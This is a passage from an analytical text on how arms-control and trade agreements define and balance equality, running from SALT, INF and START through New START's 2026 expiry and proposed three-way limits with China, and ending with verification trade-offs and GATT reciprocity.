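Three months later President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok, and they settled on equal numbers. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles (long-range missiles and bombers) until the end of 1985, and up to 1,320 of them could be missiles with MIRVs. From their 1972 totals, the United States could add about 200 and the Soviet Union had to remove about 100.

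Besides their numerical lead, the Soviets gave up on counting American nuclear weapons based near their borders. *Vladivostok and Beyond*, by Firmage and Henry, points out that the accord left these out, along with the British and French forces. The United States failed to get any reduction in the largest Soviet missiles, of which the Soviets could keep about 300. It also accepted an equal ceiling on MIRVs although it was well ahead in them, which gave the Soviet Union room to catch up.

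The accord gave Jackson the equal limits he had asked for, but Firmage and Henry thought it did almost nothing to slow the competition in weapons quality. Both sides could add warheads almost without limit.

### SALT II and the argument over equal totals

Carter tried in 1977 to get much lower limits than those of Vladivostok. Brezhnev refused to reopen the bargain, and the treaty that he and Carter signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979 kept its structure. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets these limits for each side:

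| | Maximum for each side |
|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles, at first | 2,400 |
| All delivery vehicles, from 1981 | 2,250 |
| Missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 |

The lower ceiling of 2,250 was the same for both sides, but the Soviet Union would have had to make most of the cuts. The two governments had agreed on a list of their 1979 holdings, which showed 2,504 delivery vehicles for the Soviet Union and 2,283 for the United States. The Soviets would have had to dismantle about 250 and the Americans about 30.

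Many American critics thought the treaty counted the wrong things. Firmage and Henry had already warned in 1975 that, under the Vladivostok limits, the Soviet Union could increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 1,410 to 6,700 or more by 1985, because those missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. An attack with two warheads aimed at each of the 1,054 American silos would use less than a third of that total.

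American submarine missiles could not destroy Soviet silos in return, because they lacked the accuracy and power. Schlesinger feared that a president left without land-based missiles could attack little except Soviet cities, and that the Soviets would then destroy American cities in reply. Two forces of 2,400 could therefore be equal in number while only one threatened the other's missiles.

The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979) presents the arguments of both camps. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, said the limits were so high that they had nothing to do with effective arms control. Rowny, whom Jackson had picked for the delegation, told senators in July 1979 that the United States would for the first time be unable to maintain parity.

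Carter's officials replied that the two forces were essentially equal in overall power, so differences in particular parts did not matter much. They argued that American submarines and bombers would survive an attack on the silos and could still destroy the Soviet Union. Some official assessments had supported this view in 1972, when the Joint Chiefs considered a successful strike on the silos extremely difficult, if not impossible, and the Air Force thought the danger was greatly exaggerated. But Soviet missiles had improved since then.

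The officials also compared the treaty with having no treaty, as Kissinger had done. Leslie Gelb of the State Department estimated that American spending on strategic forces would rise by 20 to 40 percent with SALT II and by 50 to 60 percent without it. Defense Secretary Harold Brown estimated that the treaty would save up to $30 billion over a decade. Eugene Rostow, a leading opponent, called the administration's cost claims fanciful.

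The critics were right that equal totals did not measure the threat to American silos. SALT II reduced that threat compared with the Vladivostok accord by limiting land-based missiles with MIRVs to 820 and each missile to ten warheads, but it still allowed several thousand warheads on them. The critics' case was weaker because the United States had spent seven years asking for cuts in the largest Soviet missiles without getting any. Rejecting the treaty would have left the Soviets with those missiles and removed the treaty's other limits.

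The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to delay consideration of the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* says that each government nevertheless promised to respect the limits as long as the other did. President Ronald Reagan kept to this arrangement until May 1986, when he said that Soviet violations had ended it. He added that the United States would still not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union if the threat did not change significantly.

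Equal numbers, which the Senate had insisted on, were not enough to get a treaty through. They removed an easy objection, but senators could still argue about what the numbers left out and whether the Soviets deserved an agreement at all.

### Equality and equal security

Soviet negotiators had a different idea of fairness, which they called "equality and equal security". They thought a country's limit should reflect all the threats it faced. The Soviet Union had to consider American missiles, American aircraft in Europe, British and French submarines and, after its split with Beijing, China, while the United States had only one serious nuclear opponent. A Soviet general could therefore reasonably argue that equal limits of 2,400 left his country less secure than the United States.

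The Americans objected that the rule had no obvious stopping point. If the Soviet Union could have extra missiles because of France, the United States could ask for extra missiles to protect West Germany and Japan. Equal numbers are cruder, but both sides can tell when they have reached them.

Each side got something from the compromise. The Vladivostok statement, preserved in the Ford Library's *Strategic Arms Limitations Talks*, says that the new agreement will rest on "the principle of equality and equal security", a phrase repeated in the preamble of SALT II. The limits were the equal numbers that Jackson had demanded, and they left out the British, French and nearby American weapons. The U.S. Congress (1972) had used similarly flexible language in its resolution approving SALT I, which endorsed a passage from the Moscow summit about respecting both countries' security interests "based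 on the principle of equality".

The wording let Brezhnev say at home that the West had accepted his principle, but Soviet negotiators brought up the British and French forces again in the 1980s.

### Unequal cuts to zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is the clearest case of unequal cuts leading to an equal result. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

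The Soviets gave up 2.2 missiles for each American one. The imbalance in warheads was even larger, because about 650 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s with three warheads each. When Reagan first proposed zero for both sides in 1981, many people thought he had chosen terms Moscow was sure to reject.

Gorbachev had reasons to accept them. The new American missiles in Europe could hit the Soviet Union, some within minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles could reach American allies but not the continental United States. By the Soviet standard of equal security, the Soviet Union was giving up weapons that posed no direct threat to American territory in exchange for removing a direct threat to its own. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and he dropped the demand to count British and French missiles.

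A limit of zero for both sides was also easy to defend in public. Nobody in Washington had to explain why the Soviet Union had a higher limit, and the larger Soviet cuts helped sell the treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5. The Soviet government had to explain why it was destroying 1,846 missiles while the Americans destroyed 846, but it had no elected legislature with the power and habit of rejecting treaties. If the numbers had been reversed, the Senate vote would probably have been much closer.

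The ban lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that China, which was never a party, had built large numbers of missiles in the banned range. A ban on only two countries had become less attractive as China built up its missile force.

### From START I to New START

Later treaties on long-range weapons kept the equal ceilings and lowered them:

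| | Delivery vehicles, each side | Warheads, each side |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 2,250 | No overall limit |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed | 1,550 deployed |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the treaties counted weapons in different ways.

START I partly addressed the complaint that equal totals hid an unequal threat. Within its equal overall ceilings, it limited each side to 1,540 warheads on heavy land-based missiles. Only the Soviet Union had them, so the rule halved its heavy missile force from 308 to 154 and required no cuts from the United States. Because the limit formally applied to both countries, the Soviets could make a one-sided cut without accepting a lower ceiling than the Americans.

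Jackson's method remained in use after his death. Krepon wrote in 2009, while the Obama administration was negotiating New START, that the Republican senator Jon Kyl was trying to define in advance what an acceptable treaty would look like. New START set equal limits, and the Senate approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26.

Equal ceilings did not produce equal forces, and neither government seems to have minded. In September 2022, when they last exchanged figures, the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540. Russia was allowed 700 but chose to put more warheads on fewer missiles.

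### After New START

New START expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits if the United States did the same. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Donald Trump turned the offer down. But Lewis (2026) says in *The 700 Club* that Washington never formally answered, and that this offended the Russians more than a refusal would have. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does.

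In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that month, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported stopgap, a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By July a Russian envoy was blaming Washington for the treaty's end, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The United States says the next agreement should include China. Trump called for three-way negotiations in September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and did not say how they might reach any. At the start of December, Kimball wrote that the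 United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

On the morning of the summit, Trump described the central difficulty in remarks quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He said that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". China's traditional position is that the two largest nuclear powers must make deep cuts before it joins any limits. Xi did not repeat that condition in his published statement for the Shenzhen meeting. The omission may be significant, or he may only have been polite as the host.

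### Why three is harder than two

Lewis puts the American stockpile at 3,748 warheads in 2023. American military estimates from March 2026 give Russia about 4,600 and China more than 600, and China is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. Here is what some familiar rules would do to those numbers, taking China's as 600:

| Rule for warheads | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | Cuts 2,748 | Cuts 3,600 | May add 400 |
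| Equal ceiling of 3,748 | No change | Cuts 852 | May add 3,148 |
| Freeze | Keeps 3,748 | Keeps 4,600 | Keeps 600 |
| Halve each stockpile | Keeps 1,874 | Keeps 2,300 | Keeps 300 |

A low equal ceiling would require the United States and Russia to destroy about three-quarters of their warheads while China built more, and a high one would let China multiply its stockpile by six. The freeze and the equal percentage cut would write China's inferiority into a treaty, as the 5:5:3 ratio did Japan's, just as China is catching up. The Chinese request that Trump described is somewhere in between. If the United States gave up 2,000 warheads and China stopped at 600, the United States would still have nearly three times as many as China.

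The Soviet idea of equal security also returns in a new form, this time as an American worry. If all three countries had 1,000 warheads, the United States would face 2,000 in the hands of two governments that are friendly with each other. A commission set up by Congress concluded in 2023 that the United States should prepare to deter both at once. Suppose American planners took this to mean matching the other two combined, while Russia insisted on equality with the United States. Write U, R and C for the three stockpiles. Then

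U = R + C and R = U

which is possible only if C is zero. If China also insists on equality with the United States, then U = 2U, and the only solution is that nobody has any. Three countries can all have the same number, but they cannot do so if one of them wants to equal the other two together.

American planners do not have to seek as many weapons as Russia and China have combined. A country that can absorb an attack and still destroy both opponents may be safe with fewer. A future Senate might not accept that argument, since equal ceilings for all three countries would allow the two opponents twice as many weapons as the United States. Russia could similarly object that it faces the combined arsenals of the United States, Britain and France.

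Kimball suggests including those two countries in a freeze. All five would stop increasing the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and add no warheads to the ones they have, while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. That would hold the forces at their present level, but China would have to give up the most because it has the largest expansion under way.

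Lewis proposes counting only missiles and bombers for now, not warheads. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China would each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. By his figures, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492. China would have about 642 if it loaded every launcher it has built. No country would have to cut anything, and satellites could do most of the checking.

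An equal ceiling is possible because the three countries are much closer together in missiles and bombers than in warheads, of which Russia has more than seven times as many as China. Lewis acknowledges that China could stay below 700 and still move towards parity by putting more warheads on its missiles. He still thinks the pledge is worth having because it would give the three governments time to talk before they commit money to larger forces.

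## Choosing what to count, checking it and revising it

Two forces can be equal only in some particular unit of account, such as launchers, warheads or tons, and a change of unit can reverse which side is ahead. Besides the 1979 totals of launchers and bombers, the SALT II documents published by the American Presidency Project list the most warheads that each type of MIRVed missile had carried in tests, which makes it possible to compare the two forces in several units:

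| Unit | United States | Soviet Union | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 | Soviet Union, by 10% |
| Heavy bombers alone | 573 | 156 | United States, by 3.7 to 1 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,046 | 752 | United States, by 39% |
| Missile warheads, at maximum loads | 9,258 | 7,484 | United States, by 24% |
| Missile throw-weight (1972) | 1 | 4 | Soviet Union, by 4 to 1 |

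The warhead totals come from multiplying the number of launchers by the largest tested load. The Soviet total therefore includes an assumed ten warheads on each of 308 heavy missiles and six on each of the other land-based missiles with MIRVs. But the American total includes only three warheads for each Minuteman III, a land-based missile, which is the number it carried in service. It had carried seven in tests, and using that number would add 2,200 warheads that did not exist. Actual loads were often below the maximum on both sides.

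The four-to-one ratio in throw-weight, or payload, comes from Senator Jackson's complaint about SALT I. The SALT II documents give no totals, but they list Soviet missiles as the heaviest of both the "heavy" and the "light" land-based types.

American and Soviet critics could therefore each use accurate numbers to show that their own country was behind, because they would be measuring different things. The number of warheads determines how many targets a force can hit now, while throw-weight is a rough guide to how many it could hit later if engineers fitted more warheads to each missile. The number of launchers is a weaker guide to both, but satellites can count them. On Jackson's figures, parity in throw-weight would have required the Soviet Union to give up three-quarters of its payload or the United States to quadruple its own.

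Even a ton can be ambiguous. At Geneva in 1927, British delegates revealed that they had been measuring battleships in "legend" tons rather than the "standard" tons of the Washington treaty. Braisted reports in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991) that the British battle fleet really came to about 604,000 tons, which put the three navies closer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3.

### The cruiser yardstick

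After the Geneva conference failed, American officials looked for a formula that would make large and small cruisers comparable. Their "yardstick" started from tonnage and discounted it for age and gun size. President Herbert Hoover asked Admiral Hilary Jones for specific values. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because the smaller gun fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60 percent of a new one. The General Board, the navy's panel of senior advisers, put it at 50 percent.

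Suppose a navy has 100,000 tons of cruisers with 6-inch guns, all at the end of their lives. If we multiply the factors, those ships count as 57,600 tons with Jones's age discount and 48,000 tons with the Board's. The difference is almost the tonnage of one heavy cruiser. A navy with many old ships would want the steeper discount because it could keep more of them under the same limit.

The Board complained that such values were subjective and preferred plain tonnage by class. The Americans also kept their values secret from the British, so the two governments were negotiating over a common measure without a shared formula for calculating it. Secretary of State Henry Stimson later recalled that Jones had dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

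The idea was useful as camouflage, and according to Braisted it brought the two governments back to negotiations. Britain reduced its cruiser claim from the 600,000 tons implied by its position at Geneva to 339,000 tons, and the General Board reluctantly accepted that figure. The remaining dispute was over whether the United States should have 18 or 21 heavy cruisers.

The London treaty of 1930 settled on 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, with the option of replacing each of the last three with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. That rate seems to have had little to do with guns, since by Jones's gun factor a new heavy cruiser of 10,000 tons was worth only about 10,400 tons of light ones. Without the three ships, the United States would have been 45,500 tons short of the British total, and a third of that is 15,166. The negotiators appear to have picked the rate that made the total tonnages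 match, which left open whether the fleets would be equal in battle.

### Counting bombers under START I

Bombers caused a similar problem in the nuclear talks. One aircraft can carry a single bomb or twenty cruise missiles, and its load can change overnight. START I dealt with this by assigning each kind of bomber a number of warheads. These are the rules for bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*:

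| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers that get the discount | First 150 | First 180 |
| Warheads counted per bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Most cruise missiles allowed per bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Most warheads counted at the discount | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Most cruise missiles those bombers could carry | 3,000 | 2,880 |

The two countries had different aircraft, so the treaty gave them different numbers, but each aircraft could carry up to twice what the treaty counted, and the total discounts were almost the same. Any further bombers with cruise missiles counted as the full number of missiles they were equipped to carry. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one warhead however many it could hold.

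A country at the treaty's ceiling of 6,000 warheads could therefore have well over 7,000. One justification is that bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack, so a discount that shifts warheads from missiles to bombers makes both sides safer. The discount also favours the country with more bombers, which had long been the United States.

New START went further and counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead. The discount was supposed to favour slow weapons, but the Federation of American Scientists (2010) objected that American and Russian bombers could carry between 6 and 20 weapons each, and that either country could put the warheads it "saved" on fast ballistic missiles. If a country has 60 bombers, for example, counting ten warheads per bomber would use 600 of its 1,550-warhead limit and leave 950 for missiles. Counting one per bomber leaves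 1,490.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the rule as a continuation of START I's practice. It also pointed out that satellites and other national intelligence can track the number of Russian bombers but not the number of warheads at their bases, so a more accurate rule would have been harder to check.

### The Backfire bomber

In the SALT II talks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether to count the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called Backfire. It could attack anywhere in NATO Europe at low altitude and return home. Whether it could attack the United States depended on assumptions about the mission. Its combat radius without refuelling was a little over 2,500 nautical miles, according to *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, by US Air Force colonel Stephen Croker. That was too short for a return trip to the United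 States, but the bomber might have reached the country one way.

Refuelling in the air would have extended the Backfire's range, and the aircraft had a probe for it. American negotiators were reluctant to make this argument because their own bombers relied heavily on refuelling and Washington wanted to keep its tanker aircraft out of the talks. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency also disagreed about what the Backfire could do, and the chief American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, concluded that his side had a weak case.

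The Soviet Union had a strong reason to refuse, because it would have to give up another missile or bomber for each Backfire counted towards the ceiling. It could also point out that 75 American FB-111s, smaller bombers that raised the same question, had been left out of the preliminary discussions.

The negotiators left the Backfire outside the ceiling. Brezhnev gave Carter a written promise that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not increase its production rate. He confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could add about 195 Backfires before SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, without having to remove any missiles to stay under the ceiling. That was equal to almost 9 percent of the 2,250 the treaty allowed. The Soviet government could also break the refuelling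 promise on the first day of a war.

Elsewhere, negotiators used visible differences to separate aircraft that counted from similar ones that did not. SALT II gave the Soviet Union six months to alter 31 Myasishchev tankers so that observers could see they were unable to work as heavy bombers. START I left out 37 Soviet Bear D aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets promised in letters that these were equipped only for maritime operations, and agreed to exhibit them and restrict where they were based. These arrangements are more reliable than a promise about intentions because someone can inspect the aircraft.

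### Moving effort to what isn't counted

Once a treaty limits one type of weapon, the cheapest way to get stronger is often to build another, as the navies did with heavy cruisers after 1922. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 and Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had started only two, but by February 1929 it had 23 built, under construction or authorised.

The launcher freeze of 1972 had the same weakness, since a country could put more warheads on each missile. SALT II included many rules to block this and other substitutions, and they account for much of the treaty's length. It banned putting more warheads on existing land-based missiles than the tested maximum. It also banned storing spare missiles at launch sites beyond normal needs, and systems for quickly reloading silos. Neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 32 percent while modernising it. Each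 could introduce only one new type of light land-based missile, and a change of more than 5 percent in a missile's length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight made it a new type.

START I added a third limit to those on delivery vehicles and warheads: 3,600 metric tons of missile throw-weight for each side. A country that responded to the limit on delivery vehicles by building bigger missiles would run into the one on throw-weight. The drafters also anticipated that someone might design a large new missile, test it with one warhead and add more later. For most new missiles, they set a minimum count based on 40 percent of the throw-weight. If a missile can carry 2,000 kilograms and its lightest tested warhead weighs 150, then

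0.4 × 2,000 / 150 = 5.3

and the missile counts as at least five warheads, even if it has never carried more than one.

Extra units close loopholes, but each one gives the parties another number to argue about and another thing to inspect. Some weapons will still be left out. By the time New START came up for renewal in 2021, some American experts were more worried about shorter-range nuclear weapons and new types that Putin had announced, which the treaty did not cover. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, says they wanted only a short extension, conditional on Russia negotiating about those weapons. President Joe Biden's administration agreed to the full five years without conditions.

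### Low ceilings and hidden weapons

A hidden stock of 10 weapons is 10 percent of a ceiling of 100 and 50 percent of a ceiling of 20. If a government can tolerate a hidden advantage of 10 percent, its inspectors need to find a stock of 10 under the higher ceiling and a stock of 2 under the lower one, which is harder because smaller stocks are easier to hide.

Suppose there are 100 possible hiding places, the cheat puts one weapon in each place it uses, and inspectors visit 20 places at random. If there are 10 hidden weapons, the inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If there are only 2, the chance that they miss both is

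(80/100) × (79/99) = 0.64

so they have only a 36 percent chance of success. To get back to 90 percent, they would have to visit nearly 70 of the 100 places. A fivefold cut in the ceiling has made them do about three and a half times as much inspecting. A cheat who put both weapons in the same place would be even harder to catch.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) reach the same conclusion from a formal model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power more under a limit of zero. High ceilings therefore have a practical advantage, although disarmament campaigners often dislike them.

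### Inspections that help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that increasing inspections to guard against cheating can make an agreement impossible. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, or discover that the army stationed there is weaker than it looked.

In one model, one state may arm secretly while the other watches. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of access. It must also reveal so little else that the watching state isn't tempted to attack, or to arm in order to exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. For example, if one government needs an 80 percent chance of catching a violation, but the access required for anything above 60 percent would expose the other to attack, they can't reach a deal.

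If inspections revealed only whether the arming state was complying, the model implies that the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The arming state could allow enough inspection to make cheating pointless. This result depends on the two states being able to agree on how to divide the benefits.

The problem is worst for things that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods, so computer chips may be hard to count. It is also worse when the inspected sites contain other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, whereas making weapons is quick, could happen at many military bases and can look like ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would therefore need far more access to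 check a ban on making weapons.

Their historical evidence fits the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to keep Germany weak, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. The powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. SALT I and SALT II likewise relied on satellites and other "national technical means". In SALT II, each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation, and not to encode missile test data where this would impede verification. Such promises improve monitoring without giving foreign inspectors access to military bases.

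Coe and Vaynman say that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. They also report that Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. That plan gave the government another reason to keep inspectors away, and it is difficult to tell how much each reason mattered.

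The trade-off can become more or less severe. American and Soviet negotiators thought it was severe in the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles and mild in the second, which produced the INF Treaty and its inspections. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger thinks that combining monitoring with security would be harder in South Asia or the Middle East, where forces are relatively small. If a country has only a few dozen missiles, an inspector who locates them has most of the information an attacker needs.

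The model also assumes that a state that detects cheating will respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts this. It argues that the United States usually avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Sometimes this is sensible, because a small breach may do less harm than losing the remaining limits. But a rival that expects such patience can cheat as much as it thinks the other side will tolerate, and better inspection does not solve that problem.

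### Short terms, reviews and exits

Any unit of account soon becomes inaccurate as new weapons appear and old ones improve, and one side may turn out to have gained far more than either expected. Governments can prepare for this by building flexibility into an agreement. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, divide flexibility into two kinds. Adaptive flexibility lets a member respond to a special difficulty while the agreement stays in place, as the escalator clause did in the London naval treaty. Transformative flexibility lets the members rewrite the agreement, often because it expires and they have to negotiate a new one.

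They expect states to want more flexibility when the future is uncertain and when the division of benefits is in dispute. If an agreement is meant to last for decades, each side has a reason to fight over every detail, because a bad bargain will hurt for that long. A short agreement lowers the stakes, because parties who discover after five years that their counting rule favoured one of them can correct it in the next agreement. For states that worry about relative gains, this limits how large an accidental gap can become.

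Flexibility also has drawbacks, because each renegotiation takes time and lets every party hold up the agreement until it gets a larger share. These problems grow with the number of parties, so Koremenos and colleagues expect large groups to choose less flexible agreements. They note that commodity agreements among about forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7, a group of seven rich countries.

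The project's concluding article, *Rational Design* (2001), reports what eight studies found. The evidence supported a link between flexibility and uncertainty about the future in all five studies that examined it, a link between flexibility and disputes over distribution in three of four, and a link between flexibility and the number of parties in the only study that looked at it. These results are encouraging, but the studies covered subjects such as trade, aviation, pollution and prisoners of war, and none was about arms limits between rivals. One of the studies, by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, found that states prefer rigid rules when each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it promised, as is often the case with arms limits.

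SALT II combined several of these devices. The main treaty was to last until the end of 1985, but a protocol restricting mobile land-based missiles and some long-range cruise missiles would expire four years earlier. This let the two sides postpone their hardest disagreements. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would update the agreed figures, discuss suspected violations and consider amendments.

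A short term suits a country that expects to be stronger when the agreement ends. Its rival will want a longer one, so the parties may bargain over the length as hard as they would have bargained over the limits. An expiry date puts pressure on governments to negotiate, but they may still fail to agree. New START had a ten-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), and even after the five-year extension it ended with nothing to replace it.

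Review conferences carry less risk, because the existing limits continue if the meeting fails. The naval powers had scheduled one for 1931, and the American General Board used that date as a reason to refuse any earlier discussion of battleship tonnage. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. For its first thirty years, its members met every two years and any change needed unanimous consent. After that, individual members could press for renegotiation under majority rule, with decades of experience to draw on.

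A withdrawal clause lets a government leave legally. Under SALT II, either party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events, which it had to specify, had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Each government would decide for itself whether events met that condition, so the notice period was the more important protection. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023 without withdrawing from the treaty. The treaty stayed in force for three more years, but the United States lost much of its ability to check Russia's numbers.

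How much notice is enough depends on how fast a country can build. At 30 Backfires a year, the Soviet Union would have added 15 bombers in six months, which the United States could easily have tolerated. If a country can prepare a breakout in secret and finish it within weeks of giving notice, six months is far too long for its rival to wait before responding.

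## Balanced concessions, side payments and shared benefits

Matched concessions, side payments and shared benefits can keep an agreement balanced without equal limits. Governments use these methods most in trade and environmental agreements, where it is often unclear what to count under an equal limit. They have also used them to control nuclear weapons.

### Reciprocity in the trade system

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of the World Trade Organization's rules, rests on exchanged concessions. Country A might lower its tariff on country B's machinery in return for B lowering its tariff on A's wheat. Each records its new rate in a schedule and promises not to exceed it.

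Under the WTO's *Article XXVIII Modification of Schedules*, a government that later wants to raise a tariff above the promised rate must first negotiate with the country that originally obtained the concession and with the product's main supplier. It must also consult any other country with a substantial share of the trade. Normally it offers lower tariffs on other goods as compensation. If the talks fail, it may raise the tariff anyway, and the affected countries then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own.

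Suppose country A buys $400 million of machinery a year from country B and raises its tariff on that machinery from 5 to 15 percent. If B buys $400 million of wheat a year from A, B could raise its wheat tariff by the same amount. This restores what a GATT negotiating paper calls the "balance of advantage", but both countries now trade less. The escalator clause in the 1930 naval treaty similarly kept the ratio between fleets by letting everyone build more.

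To apply the "substantially equivalent" rule, members have had to work out which years' trade to count and how to average different tariffs. Under the rules, a country that raises its tariff should not have to give compensation or face retaliation worth more than the concession it withdrew. The rules originally favoured large exporters, because usually only one country could count as the main supplier. A 1994 understanding added a place in the negotiations for the country where the affected trade makes up the largest share of total exports, which helps small countries.

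Reciprocity balances trade concessions, which are only a rough guide to power. B's machinery sales might help it build an industry with military uses, while A's wheat sales would not do the same for A. Trade negotiators can accept this partly because tariffs are easy to reverse. If A regrets the bargain after a year, it can raise its tariff again, but it cannot take back the skills B's engineers have learned.

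### Grieco's test of the Tokyo Round

Grieco's best evidence for the importance of relative gains comes from trade. In *Cooperation among Nations*, first published in 1990, Grieco (2018) studied six codes that GATT members negotiated in the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979. The codes covered non-tariff barriers, such as technical standards and rules that favour domestic suppliers. They applied only to governments that signed them, and Kemper (1980) warned in a World Bank paper that countries that did not sign would lose material benefits.

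Grieco used archives to follow how the United States and the European Community carried out the codes in the 1980s, and compared two theories of cooperation. Liberal institutionalists thought the main obstacle was cheating, so they expected cooperation to go better where a few governments met often and each stood to gain. Realists expected a government to hold back if it thought its partner would gain more.

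The codes had mixed results, according to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's argument. The codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well, as did the rules on countervailing duties (extra tariffs on subsidised imports). Those on technical standards, anti-dumping and government purchasing did moderately well. The rules on subsidies themselves did badly.

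The Community cooperated where it was satisfied with its share of the gains and resisted where it expected the United States to gain more. For example, it opposed extending the purchasing code to state-owned companies. Europe had many more of them, so American firms would have gained a much larger new market than European firms.

The Community also worried about balance among its own members, so it refused to include value-added tax in the value of a government contract. The purchasing code covered only contracts above a threshold, and including the tax would have opened more contracts in countries with high rates. With a threshold of 150,000, for example, a contract worth 130,000 before tax would stay below it at a 10 percent tax rate (143,000) but exceed it at 20 percent (156,000).

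Anti-dumping was an exception to the pattern. The Community was content with its share, but Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close a loophole. The agreement would have let the Americans and Europeans keep their existing systems while stopping other countries from creating similar ones.

Knowt also lists several failures of the institutionalist predictions. The purchasing code had the fewest members but only moderate success, and the committees that met most often were among the least effective. The evidence about meetings is weak, because a committee with more disputes has more reason to meet. The Community resisted the purchasing and technical codes even though it was gaining from both, which is stronger evidence against the predictions.

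Even so, a government might resist because it is bargaining for a better deal or because domestic industries object. European suppliers to state-owned companies would have lost contracts to American competitors even if no one in Brussels had worried about American power. Milner, who reviewed the book, criticised recent research on cooperation for neglecting domestic politics.

*The Same Old Game* (1993) supports Grieco. It examined the European Community's part in three sets of trade talks between 1985 and 1991 and concluded that relative gains had been decisive. One set was with three Central European states much weaker than the Community. If relative gains mattered there too, it was probably not because the Community feared they would use their gains to build armies.

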